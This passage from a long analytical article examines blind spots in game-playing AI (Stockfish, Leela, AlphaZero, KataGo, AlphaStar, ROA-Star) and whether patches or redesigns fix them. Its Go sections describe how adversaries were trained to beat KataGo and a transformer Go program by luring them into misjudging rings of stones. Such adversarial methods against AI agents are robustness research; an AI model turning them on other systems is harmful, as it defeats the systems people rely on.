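| Gain | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| No harm | −1.75 and 0.25 | −1.75 and 0.25 |

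These tests can easily miss a real repair. Suppose a flaw turns a draw into a loss in one game in 10,000. A draw is worth half a point, so the flaw costs

0.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00005 points a game.

Between equal opponents, one Elo point is worth about 0.00144 points a game, so the flaw costs about 0.035 Elo. If the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average over n games has a standard error of 0.3/√n. For the flaw to show up at two standard errors, we need

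2 × 0.3/√n = 0.00005,

which gives √n = 12,000 and n = 144 million games. The Stockfish tests described below used about 200,000 games at most.

Using the table's values, a perfect repair in this example would pass the fast test for gains about 5% of the time and the slow one about 1% of the time. Its chance of passing a no-harm test would be about 91% if the extra code didn't slow the engine, but about 3% if it slowed the engine enough to lose 2 Elo.

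Stockfish's developers seem to have fixed a bug in how the engine handled repeated positions. If the same position occurs three times, a player can claim a draw. According to a user in the Lichess forum thread *Strange evaluation*, Stockfish stopped accounting for the earlier positions when someone entered the repeating move by hand. The user wrote that the developers knew about the bug but had decided to leave it because their attempted fix slightly lowered the engine's Elo rating. Another commenter replied that they had fixed it in Lichess's own copy of Stockfish and that the official developers eventually fixed it too. The thread gives no test results, so this is only the users' account.

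Stockfish's developers test this way mostly to save computing time. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, good values balance the number of games a test needs against the smallest gain that can pass, and Stockfish's are already the strictest the wiki lists. Waiting for 144 million games on every bug would halt development. The test also fits the engine's purpose. One programmer wrote in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* that engines "are not developed to understand Chess" but to beat other programs.

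### Stalemate traps

A chess game is drawn by stalemate when the player to move has no legal move and isn't in check. A losing player can sometimes force this draw by offering their last movable piece where the opponent has to capture it. Stockfish could overlook this trick because it saves time by skipping moves that seem to lose material. Giving away a rook is nearly always a mistake, so the search often skipped the one move that forced the draw.

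In April 2025, a contributor added code for this. One part checks for stalemate when a player has just lost their last rook or queen and has only a king and pawns left, which is when stalemate is most common. According to the contributor's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025), the measure "does not gain elo" but stops Stockfish from losing or drawing games "in an awkward way". The developers accepted this targeted patch although nobody expected it to make the engine stronger overall.

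The original repair has needed a fair amount of upkeep since. A follow-up in May 2025 took 148,512 slow games to pass (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250525-1855*, 2025). In August a developer fixed a rare bug in the new code, and the fast test alone took 203,008 games (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250817-2035*, 2025). In April 2026 someone simplified the check again, after 171,232 fast games (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260415-1815*, 2026). Together, those three tests took more than half a million games.

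The release notes for Stockfish 18 report that it detects stalemates "significantly better than previous versions", but give no figures. They attribute the improvement to general search refinements and don't mention the patch by name, so it's hard to tell how much the patch contributed.

Other reported problems have gone unfixed for months. On 30 November 2025, the same contributor fixed a problem that made Stockfish get stuck during its search, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025). Users had reported it as issue 5023. That report was at least six months old by then, because it has a lower number than the stalemate follow-up of May 2025 (6088), and GitHub numbers a project's issues and proposed changes in one sequence.

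### Fortresses and the Penrose position

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side can't win but can keep the opponent out forever. Engines often misjudge fortresses because, in every position the search reaches, the stronger side has a large material advantage that it can't use to win.

The most famous example is a problem by the mathematician Roger Penrose, which the newly founded Penrose Institute published in March 2017. According to ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), he designed it to defeat a computer but be solvable for people. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. If White keeps the king on light squares, Black can't make progress and the game is a draw.

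Dann Corbit, who helped to create a standard set of test positions for engines, guessed in the *Penrose Puzzle* thread that every strong engine would evaluate the position wrongly but still draw it in a game. He also thought that special code could recognise it in a fraction of a second, but would probably make an engine weaker overall. Another user in the thread got a modified Stockfish to show the right evaluation by stepping forward through the moves and back again. A message in ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* suggested that nobody had solved the problem because programmers weren't interested in something so unlikely to happen, "or they are simply lazy".

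Stockfish's developers made one repair aimed at fortresses, around June 2021. Stockfish then had two ways to evaluate a position: a fast hand-written formula and a slower neural network. To save time, it used the formula when one side was far ahead in material, which is where the formula misjudges fortresses. Stockfish already switched gradually to the network when pieces were moving back and forth. The change, described in Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker*, made it switch sooner, so that the search would spend less time on fortresses and more on lines that mattered.

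This repair made the engine roughly 0.9 Elo stronger. In 73,616 slow games, the changed version won 2,326 and lost 2,143. It passed the test for gains, then passed again against a newer version of Stockfish. So an engine can benefit from a better understanding of fortresses even if it rarely plays one, because it wastes less time on them. But the repair dealt with a fault in the formula, and the developers removed the whole formula in August 2023, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. By then, the formula was about 250 Elo weaker than the network.

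Zahavy and colleagues tested how much better engines had become at such positions. Their Penrose set has 53 positions, including two by Penrose, variations on both, and other fortresses. An engine solves a position if its evaluation is within 0.25 of the true result, where a loss is 0, a draw is 0.5 and a win is 1. The researchers compared Stockfish 8, which was current when Penrose published his problem, with Stockfish 15 and Crystal, a version of Stockfish that another programmer had modified to detect fortresses.

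| Engine | Solved with 2 minutes a move | Solved with 20 minutes a move |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |

Stockfish improved a lot in those years, probably mainly as a by-product of its neural network and better search, since the one known fortress patch was small. It still failed on more than 40% of the positions. Crystal's special code helped most when time was short. With 20 minutes a move, Crystal solved only one more position than ordinary Stockfish 15.

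The researchers also tried small changes to Penrose's position on a web version of Stockfish, which wasn't running at full strength. With only one of the three bishops left, Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw, but with two it was wrong. It was right again when they replaced the second bishop with three pawns, which are worth about the same, and wrong when they added a fourth. A person who understands why the original is a draw would have no trouble with any of these positions. Stockfish seems to have improved at some fortresses without becoming able to evaluate them in general.

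The release notes for Stockfish 18 say it also evaluates fortresses significantly better, but again give no figures. Anyone could measure this by running the latest version on all 53 positions printed in the paper.

Chess engines still had trouble recognising some draws in March 2026. In the forum thread *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement*, Peter Martan tested a composed position from 2025 in which White can draw. A development version of Stockfish evaluated it as a draw only after he had played through the solution as far as White's eighth move. It then kept that evaluation when he returned to the starting position. Users had needed much the same method for the Penrose position nine years earlier. Leela found the right first move immediately but did not recognise the draw until it was shown the tenth.

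### Plaskett's puzzle

Plaskett's puzzle is a chess problem that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to several top players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. The solution takes about 15 moves, in which White sacrifices a knight while already behind in material and promotes pawns to pieces other than queens.

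In 2018, Plaskett's puzzle could be difficult for engines even with plenty of time. In the thread *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes*, MikeGL quotes a user who stopped the engine McCain after 20 minutes without a solution, although the thread's title suggests that another attempt worked.

In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 on an ordinary desktop processor. After 77 seconds, the winning move wasn't among the engine's top five, and it rated Black as clearly better. After 18 minutes, it found the move and estimated White's chance of winning at 91%. Black can avoid checkmate in the original puzzle, so the researchers also tested a corrected version, which Stockfish solved in 24 minutes.

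The delay occurs because Stockfish saves time by searching the most promising moves first and later ones less deeply. The knight sacrifice looks poor, so it probably comes near the end of the list. As the overall search deepens, Stockfish eventually searches even the later moves deeply enough to find the checkmate.

Leela didn't solve the corrected puzzle even after examining 60 million positions. Its network gave the winning first move a 7.4% chance of being best, compared with 15.8% for a knight capture, so the search spent 92.5% of its effort on the capture and only 7.4% on the winning move. Once the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

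Developers could easily store the answer to Plaskett's puzzle, but that would help with only one position. Making Stockfish search unlikely sacrifices more deeply everywhere would help with many similar puzzles but slow it down in every ordinary game. Spending less time on unlikely moves makes the engine strong, but also causes this weakness. Stockfish 14 solved the puzzle as a by-product of deep search, and Maharaj and colleagues didn't test an older version to see whether it had improved.

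### Missed checkmates

The best record of a weakness across versions is matetrack, a collection of 6,554 positions in which one side can force checkmate. Its software counts how many of these mates an engine finds. The Stockfish developers use it when they change how the engine searches for mates, usually letting the engine examine at most one million positions per problem.

In autumn 2025, a contributor investigated why Stockfish sometimes found a checkmate and then lost track of it. The repair, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025), passed the fast test for gains but failed the slow one, with 19,423 wins and 19,519 losses in 75,360 games. The developers accepted it anyway, which shows that they can make an exception to their rule for a useful repair. The slow test's result fits a change with no effect on strength, so the repair probably didn't weaken the engine.

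Two more changes followed in August 2026, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026). The developers' notes give these results:

| Date of the change | Mates found before | Mates found after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 November 2025 | 3,337 | 3,437 |
| 10 August 2026 | 3,098 | 3,155 |
| 24 August 2026 | 3,202 | 3,700 |

Each change helped, but Stockfish got worse at finding mates between the first and the second. It found 3,437 after the November repair and 3,098 by the following August. Other changes made in those nine months had caused a loss more than three times as large as the repair's gain. They had presumably all passed their own tests, because missing a mate rarely changes the result when the engine is already winning. The last change then more than made up for the loss.

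An automatic check of how many mates Stockfish finds might have caught the decline. Since June 2024, Stockfish's automatic checks have included 2,000 matetrack positions, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240615-1006* (2024), but the checks on these positions only confirm that any mate Stockfish announces is complete and legal.

A repair can also improve an engine's results on one set of positions and worsen them on another. After the 10 August change, the engine found 57 more mates in matetrack, but on a separate collection of 280 problems, the number of mates it found fell from 150 to 141.

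Long mates are a bigger problem. Uski's *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11* used the 600 longest mates in matetrack, which take 16 to 126 moves, and gave each engine ten seconds on six processor cores. Stockfish 11 found 288, Stockfish 18 found 268, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, found 243. Results with several cores vary a little from run to run, so the gap between the two newest versions may be partly luck. But there is no sign of improvement since 2020, even though version 19 is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18, according to its release notes. Version 19 did solve some classic problems very quickly, including a mate in 11.

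Current computers can find most of these mates. Huntsman, an engine that specialises in finding mates, found 443 of the same 600. In an earlier test, reported in Uski's *Huntsman and Stockfish matetrack*, it solved 96% of the whole collection with ten seconds for each position. Stockfish could presumably borrow some of Huntsman's methods, but they may well make it worse at normal chess.

Earlier tests on composed problems gave similar results. OzProblems' *Stockfish and another modern classic more-mover* describes a retest of a mate in nine, which the writer made easier by starting further into the solution. Stockfish 10 solved it with seven moves left, while the earlier attempt had succeeded only with six. Stockfish 10 still failed with eight or nine moves left, even when given an hour. The writer had also switched to running Stockfish on his own computer, which may explain part of the improvement.

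### Leela's aimless play in won positions

Leela had a different problem with winning, because its network learned to estimate who would win but not how soon. If the network is equally sure of a win in five moves and a win in 50, Leela has no reason to choose the faster one and may move its pieces back and forth for a long time before making progress. Users were already discussing its endgame play in September 2018, in a forum thread called *Leela (lack of) endgame technique*.

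The developers responded by adding a "moves left" output to the network in version 0.25 of Leela's software, which predicts how much longer the game will last (Lc0 2020, release notes). When several moves win, the search can use this prediction to prefer the quickest win. The developers also hoped to use the output in training games, so that the network would learn from more purposeful play and might stop shuffling on its own.

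This repair was targeted, but it took much more work than adding a rule to a finished program. Every part of the software that ran the network had to support the new output, and someone had to train new networks that used it. That training was only beginning when the notes came out, so they could include only the hoped-for result. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) lists the output among Leela's additions to the AlphaZero design, so it did become part of the engine.

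A useful retest would start from won positions, play each one once with the output on and once with it off, and count the moves to checkmate. A test of playing strength would miss most of the benefit, because a win in 150 moves counts the same as a win in 40.

### Searching for contradictions

All the reports so far began when a person noticed something odd. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found flaws automatically. Nobody can say for certain how a complicated chess position should be evaluated, but if two evaluations of the same position disagree, at least one is wrong.

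The researchers used four checks on Leela:

- **Turned boards.** Without pawns or castling, turning or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game.
- **Swapped colours.** If White and Black trade positions and the other player is to move, the evaluation should stay the same for the player to move.
- **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change who is winning.
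- **Recommended moves.** The evaluation should stay about the same after Leela's own choice of best move.

The last three checks used 400,000 positions from the middle of master-level games, and the check with turned boards used 200,000 artificial positions. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which is already enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

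| Check | Evaluations differ by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Turned boards | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate.

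Eight times as much search reduced failures on the recommended moves by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also looked for failures deliberately. They started with random boards, kept those on which Leela's evaluation changed most when the board was rotated by a half-turn, and repeatedly made small changes to them. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, this method found up to nine times as many large failures as checking random boards. A low failure rate on ordinary positions can therefore understate what an attacker could find.

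Stockfish 15.1 also failed all four checks in some positions. Its figures aren't directly comparable with Leela's, because it more readily scores a position as a certain win or loss. Stockfish's old hand-written formula was more consistent than its neural network when the researchers gave the formula enough extra search to match Leela's strength. With equal search, the formula lost this advantage and was much worse on turned boards. The researchers took this as slight evidence that deeper search improves consistency more than a better evaluation does.

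Some of these flaws could be repaired exactly. If a program always put a pawnless board in one standard orientation before evaluating it, every version of that board would get the same result. Leela's 2020 release had added an input format that allows boards to be flipped and rotated. Fluri and colleagues still found failures on rotated boards in release 0.29, so either the network they tested didn't use that format or the format didn't cover every case. Even a perfect repair would only make the evaluations agree, and they could still all be wrong.

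### Training AlphaZero on the positions it fails

Zahavy and colleagues also trained their own versions of AlphaZero to find out why it failed on hard positions and whether practice would help. A quickly trained version solved only 3.6% of the Penrose set. When they started half of its training games from the Penrose positions and a second, smaller set of hard puzzles, it solved 96%. They gave it no solutions, so it had to learn from the results of its own games.

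This was a far heavier dose than the fraction of a percent of training games that KataGo's developer had used against the cyclic attack. On the positions it had practised, it worked extremely well. The next two experiments tested whether AlphaZero had learned anything more general:

1. The researchers chose 36 of the 53 positions at random for training and kept 17 for the test. AlphaZero solved 15 of the 17.
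2. They instead kept back Penrose's original position and all its variations, again 17 in total, and trained on the other 36. AlphaZero solved only 2 of the 17.

In the random split, most test positions had close relatives in the training set. In the second experiment, AlphaZero had trained on many fortresses but none built like Penrose's original, and it hardly did better than before. This strongly supports the view that a repair covers the positions the agent practised on and their close relatives, but not the whole blind spot. The test had only seventeen positions, though, and training on hundreds of different fortresses might have produced a better result. The researchers saw no fundamental obstacle to solving these positions. They didn't measure how the extra training affected AlphaZero's normal play.

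The puzzles in the second, smaller set need several correct moves in a row, and AlphaZero solved 76% of them after practice. This rose to 88% when the researchers also started training games from later points in the solutions, and then to 94% when they encouraged the program to try more unusual moves. To learn a long solution, an agent has to stumble on the right moves often enough, as well as be shown the starting position.

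Their main proposal was to train a team instead of a single player. Ten players shared one neural network, which received a label identifying the current player. Nine earned the usual reward for winning and a small reward for placing their pieces differently from the others. The tenth earned only the reward for winning. The team did not train on the puzzles. For each position, every player searched separately, and a rule picked one answer from the results.

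The team was somewhat stronger than a single AlphaZero with the same training budget. It gained about 50 Elo when the researchers chose the best player for each opening, based on results in other games. On 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for engines, a single AlphaZero solved 66% and the team solved 78%. In 84% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten players found the answer, so the rule for choosing a player sometimes picked the wrong one.

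The Penrose positions were harder. A fully trained AlphaZero with a hundred times as much search as in the practice experiments solved 45% of them, and the team solved 50%. Counting a position as solved if any of the ten players got it right raised the figure only to 55%.

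## Does redesigning the agent work where patching fails?

A patch trains an agent on one kind of position at a time. A redesign might remove a whole blind spot at once, but only if it changes the design choice that caused it. One redesign trained AlphaZero as a team of ten players, and the team solved more hard chess positions than a single player did.

Researchers have suspected two main causes of KataGo's weakness with rings of stones: the type of neural network and training against copies of itself. A good test of either would give the old and new designs equal training, then train an attacker against each. Each of the Go and StarCraft II tests described here omits one of these steps.

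### Why the network came under suspicion

Until 2026, KataGo used convolutional networks. At each point on the board, a layer combines information only from a small surrounding patch, usually three points by three, so information from the far side must pass through many layers to reach that point.

Much of Go suits this method. An eye keeps a group alive only if it is real, meaning that the opponent can't force the owner to fill it in. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the usual rule that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four corner points around it, and otherwise real. This rule can be checked by looking only at a three-by-three patch centred on the eye.

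The rule fails when a group forms a ring. A false eye is normally useless because the opponent can threaten some of the stones beside it separately, and the owner has to fill the eye to save them. In a ring, those stones also connect to the rest of the group the long way round, so the opponent can't capture them separately. A ring with two false eyes can therefore be alive. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon. A player can't recognise one from a small patch of the board and has to follow the stones all the way round.

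Other programs had the same weakness. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu wrote that he had tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo on rings a couple of years before the cyclic attack appeared, and that both did badly. Tseng and colleagues also list Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable. With so many programs affected, the weakness probably has a common cause. The open-source programs all used convolutional networks, and the two closed-source ones probably did too.

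KataGo doesn't fit this theory perfectly, though. Wu told Go Magic that one of his first improvements on AlphaZero's design was a mechanism that combines information from the whole board within a single layer. This made KataGo much stronger, but it still misjudged rings. That doesn't refute the theory, because a summary of the whole board may not show which stones are connected. To test the theory properly, someone had to build a Go program without convolutions.

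### A Go program without convolutions

Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of the network with a vision transformer, a design first developed for recognising images. In each transformer layer, every point on the board can draw information directly from every other point, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. Information can therefore pass between stones on opposite sides of a ring in a single layer. They otherwise followed KataGo's training recipe closely, including self-play from scratch.

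The strongest version had 16 layers and took 563 V100 GPU-days to train, less than 3% of the GPU-days used for the 2022 KataGo network. It was weaker than a convolutional program with the same amount of search, but the researchers estimated that with 32,768 visits it matched the strongest professionals.

The researchers also paid two professionals to play the new program. It beat Yilun Yang, lost to Ryan Li, and then won a rematch against Li. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the loss began with the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening. Wu had fixed KataGo's weakness in this opening by adding examples to its training. The new program had never trained on those examples, and Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch. So the redesign didn't remove this older weakness either, and the researchers lost Wu's fix by starting from scratch.

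The program at first looked fairly safe against cyclic attacks. The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won only 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. That is still more than it should have won, since it loses to human amateurs. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits.

The retrained adversary still captured rings, but it tended to do so with small groups inside them and on very crowded boards. In one game on the website, it chose the centre for its inside group on move 17. The program finished surrounding that group on move 248 and captured it on move 255, which would normally have made the ring safe. But the adversary played back into the empty space and built a new inside group. The ring was lost by move 283, and the adversary captured it on move 335.

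Kellin Pelrine, the researcher who had beaten KataGo by hand, beat this program too, also at 65,536 visits. He gave the stones around the ring plenty of liberties so that the program would need to detect the danger early to survive, but it detected the danger too late.

The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. Information doesn't have far to travel on a board that size, even in a convolutional network, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

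Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that a program can have it without convolutions. But they didn't train a convolutional program for the same 563 GPU-days and attack it in the same way, so convolutions may still make a difference. They also accept that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might do better.

The redesign did not do better than patching either. The transformer lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. At the same number of visits, newly trained adversaries won 56% of games against the patched KataGo of May 2024, and 42% against the network that had gone through nine rounds of attack and repair. The comparison is rough, because KataGo is much stronger than the transformer and each adversary had a different amount of training. But if convolutions had been the main problem, the transformer should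 have lost far fewer games.

### A mixed network

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) reports a more encouraging result from mixing the two designs. Its network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks so that it can recognise small patterns and also compare distant parts of the board.

They chose the arrangement by training eleven small networks on a nine-by-nine board and playing each against four KataGo networks. The all-transformer network won 40% of its games, the all-convolutional one won 55%, and the best mixture won 61%. On this evidence, a pure transformer like the one Tseng and colleagues built may have been a poor choice of redesign.

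For the full-sized board, the researchers trained two ten-block networks, one convolutional and one mixed, on the same million games between strong human players. They then tested both on rings:

1. They took 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had played KataGo.
2. They used opening positions from those games in which the ring was already there.
3. Each network played the adversary 30 times from each position, for a total of 720 games.

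The adversary won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. It played 720 games against each, 30 from each of 24 starting positions. The reported margin of error is about three percentage points, which seems too small because games from the same position will often go the same way. If the starting position largely decides the result, the test is closer to 24 independent games than to 720, and the margin for each figure is more like 17 or 18 points. Even then, the gap between the networks is too large to be explained by chance.

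The researchers also had each network predict who would own the stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, which is still slightly worse than the 1 a network would score by answering 0, meaning "undecided", for every stone.

ResTNet was probably not undecided, however. A confident wrong answer costs

(1 − (−1))<sup>2</sup> = 4,

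so a network that is confidently wrong 27% of the time and right otherwise would have an error of about 1.07. That is close to the 24% of games it lost. The same sum for the convolutional network gives 65%, against 70% of games lost. The new design may well have fixed most of these rings completely and left the others as they were.

ResTNet also did better on ladders. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small add-on to predict from it whether a ladder would succeed. Accuracy rose from 59% to 80% with ResTNet, but Wu's hand-written routine calculates the answer directly.

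### Why the two results don't conflict

It may look as if one group found that transformers don't help with rings and another found that they do. But they ran different tests, as the adversary's win rates show:

| Program | Original adversary | Adversary retrained against the program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |
| Convolutional network of Ju and colleagues | 70.44% | not tested |
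| ResTNet | 23.91% | not tested |

Ju and colleagues tested only an old attack, using an adversary that had trained against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues tested their vision transformer against both an old attack and a new one. The old attack almost never won, which alone would have made the vision transformer look like a very good defence, but the new attack won more than three quarters of its games.

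The figures in the middle column aren't comparable, because the vision transformer played whole games and the other two networks started with the ring already on the board. Whole games are harder for the attacker, who must first lure the program into making a ring. ResTNet's 24% therefore doesn't mean it is worse than the vision transformer.

Ju and colleagues' comparison was better controlled because they changed only the type of network. Both networks learned from the same human games, which contain very few large rings, so the mixed network, ResTNet, must have learned more from similar experience. This is good evidence that the type of network affects how well a program handles rings, but not that ResTNet would withstand an adversary trained to beat it. The researchers suggest trying other attacks. ResTNet also learned from human games rather than self-play, so its habits may differ from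 those of a program like KataGo.

### KataGo's change of network in 2026

KataGo has now made the same switch on a much larger scale. According to its training site, the first official release that could run transformers came out on 29 July 2026. The project called them "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models" and announced on 25 August that self-play was about to start using them. In September it reported that training problems had probably made the new networks weaker than they should have been, and that the developers were experimenting with solutions. By November, KataGo's highest-rated network was a transformer.

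The new networks are good at ordinary Go. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, adopted the strongest one and advertised "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but it gave no figures and didn't mention rings. KataGo's ratings can't be used to tell whether the new networks judge rings correctly, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and two networks that both misjudge rings are unlikely to attack each other's.

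Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks. That is weak evidence of safety, because they are only a few months old and the attack on the May 2024 network took several hundred days of computing, even starting from an existing adversary. The networks are public, so anyone with the hardware could test them with a new attack. The obvious starting point is the adversary that beat the May 2024 network.

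Testing KataGo's new networks would be more informative than the test on the vision transformer, because the new networks have probably had both the patch and the redesign. They belong to the same long training run as the repaired networks, and that run has included games starting from ring positions since December 2022. None of the earlier experiments combined a patch with a redesign. The combination might work better, because a transformer could find it easier to learn a general rule about rings once it has enough examples.

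In his latest published comments, an interview with Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges "the vast majority" of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the issue is "still unsolved" as a research problem. He expects that some unusual kind of ring will still fool the network. The interview is undated and transformers don't come up in it, so he may have been talking about the older networks.

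### The case against self-play

If the type of network isn't the main cause, the training opponents might be. Tseng and colleagues point out that a self-play agent trains only against an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way, so nothing in training corrects a mistake that both make.

Their own nine rounds of attack and repair are some evidence against this explanation. The victim regularly played an adversary that did attack rings, and it still lost to the next one. But the victim had already learned to misjudge rings over years of self-play before the first round, and it met only one new adversary at a time. An agent that faced many different attackers from the start might never learn to misjudge rings.

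In the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, one forum user suggested a simpler change, training KataGo partly on toroidal Go, in which opposite edges of the board join. Rings are more common there, so ordinary self-play would produce them without anyone having to design positions. This would help only with this one blind spot.

DeepMind's league for AlphaStar was a much broader attempt to move away from pure self-play. Huang and colleagues at Tencent thought the league's exploiters had become worse at finding weaknesses, and built a new league to address this.

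### How ROA-Star changed the league

ROA-Star, the agent they produced, plays only Protoss against Protoss. Its league made two changes to AlphaStar's.

The first was to give most exploiters a particular plan to follow. The researchers took about 121,000 recorded human games, grouped the strategies in them, and chose 193. Each strategy lists the first 20 buildings or units a player makes, along with some totals for the whole game. Whenever an exploiter started again, the league gave it one of three jobs:

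- **Play a good plan better** (30% of restarts). The exploiter began as a copy of the current main agent and received one of the plans with which that agent won most often. It could then spend all its time improving the details.
- **Learn a neglected plan** (50%). The exploiter began as a network that imitates people and received a plan that the main agent was bad at carrying out.
- **Search freely** (20%), as in the original league.

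Training agents to follow neglected plans required a new reward. AlphaStar's method gave partial credit for being close to the plan, so an agent could build the common units, skip the key one, and still collect most of the reward. ROA-Star gave credit only up to the first wrong step, and also trained the exploiter directly on what it should have built at that step. In tests on six unusual plans, exploiters never got the last step right with the old reward. With the new one, they got it right in 50% to 80% of the cases where they had completed all the earlier steps.

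The other change was meant to correct AlphaStar's poor scouting by making agents predict what the opponent was doing. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network on human games to guess the opponent's hidden buildings, units and research, and fed its conclusions to the agent. They also rewarded scouting that improved the guesses. They measured the error of the predictions as

H = −Σ y ln P,

where P is the probability that the network gives to each possible answer and y is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. Every 30 seconds, the agent earned a reward equal to the largest fall in H during that time.

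Suppose the opponent has secretly built a dark shrine, which produces invisible soldiers, and the network gives this a 10% probability. Its error is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. The agent sends a scout, sees something suspicious, and the estimate rises to 80%, which lowers the error to −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. The agent's reward is the decrease in error, 2.08. If the error rises, the agent isn't penalized, because predictions get harder as a game goes on.

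### The worst-case results

The researchers rebuilt AlphaStar's league on their own hardware to have something to compare with. They trained several versions for five days each and measured how often each main agent beat the most difficult of the others:

| League | Win rate against hardest opponent |
|---|---:|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters following random plans | 12% |
| With opponent prediction only | 19% |
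| With directed exploiters only | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both changes | 50% |

Both changes helped, and they helped much more together. One plausible reason is that directed exploiters produce a wide range of strategies, and an agent learns more from practising against them if it can tell which strategy it is facing. Prediction alone raised the win rate against one specialised stalker strategy from 22% to 52%, and against three other strategies by six to ten percentage points.

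After ten days, the researchers compared ROA-Star with the rebuilt AlphaStar again, this time against every agent saved in both leagues, including the exploiters. ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any single agent was 44%, compared with 1% for AlphaStar. Their average win rates were closer, at 84% and 70%. AlphaStar was a decent player overall, but its average doesn't show that there was at least one opponent it almost never beat.

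The comparison somewhat favored ROA-Star. Each main agent had trained against the exploiters in its own league but not those in the other, and ROA-Star's exploiters used a wider range of strategies, so AlphaStar faced the more dangerous unfamiliar opponents. Every opponent was also a frozen agent left over from training. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against their Go programs, but nobody did this against the finished ROA-Star, so its true worst case could be far below 44%.

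These results also can't stand in for a retest of AlphaStar itself. The rebuilt version trained for ten days, on one map and with one race. At the 11,000 steps a second that the researchers report, this comes to

11,000 × 86,400 × 10 ≈ 9.5 billion steps,

or about a twentieth of the 190 billion they give for one of DeepMind's main agents. The 1% shows how DeepMind's method performed early in training on smaller hardware. The final AlphaStar might have done much better against the same opponents.

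### Twenty games against each professional

Huang and colleagues let strong players face the same agent repeatedly, which DeepMind never reported doing. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, who ranked between 19th and 39th among the world's professional Protoss players. The games were split into two sessions a week apart. The players could watch replays during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to try different ways to find a weakness.

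ROA-Star drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. The researchers conclude that the players found no strategy that could beat it consistently. That seems fair, and it means ROA-Star has the best evidence of any StarCraft II agent that it can resist human exploits.

But the final scores make ROA-Star look steadier than it was. It took an early lead against all three, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Jieshi and MacSed finished level with it, so they must have won more than half of the games after it took the lead. They may have been close to finding an exploit, or just getting used to a strange opponent, and nobody knows what would have happened in the next 20 games.

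Pay may also have affected the results a little. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid by result, at 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss, while Cyan chose a flat 100 yuan a game. ROA-Star scored best against Cyan, but a difference of two games could easily be luck.

The agent also played herO, then ranked second among Protoss players, in two best-of-three matches. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1. These results fit the same pattern, but five games are too few to conclude much.

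One of the professionals tried the cannon rush, the opening that had beaten AlphaStar on the official server. A video released with the paper shows ROA-Star scouting it in time and defending successfully. The paper doesn't report how many cannon rushes the agent faced or how many it stopped. The result suggests that better scouting is a good defense against the cannon rush, but because ROA-Star is a different agent, it doesn't show that DeepMind could have fixed AlphaStar just by adding better scouting.

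### Weaknesses that nobody has listed

ROA-Star's directed exploiters need a list of plans, which came from games between people. This works well for the cannon rush, which people use often enough to appear in the records. An exploiter that follows known plans would have had little chance of finding the cyclic attack in Go, which surrounds a ring of stones that the program evaluates as safe. Large rings are rare in human games, and a list of Go strategies drawn up in 2021 would hardly have included this attack.

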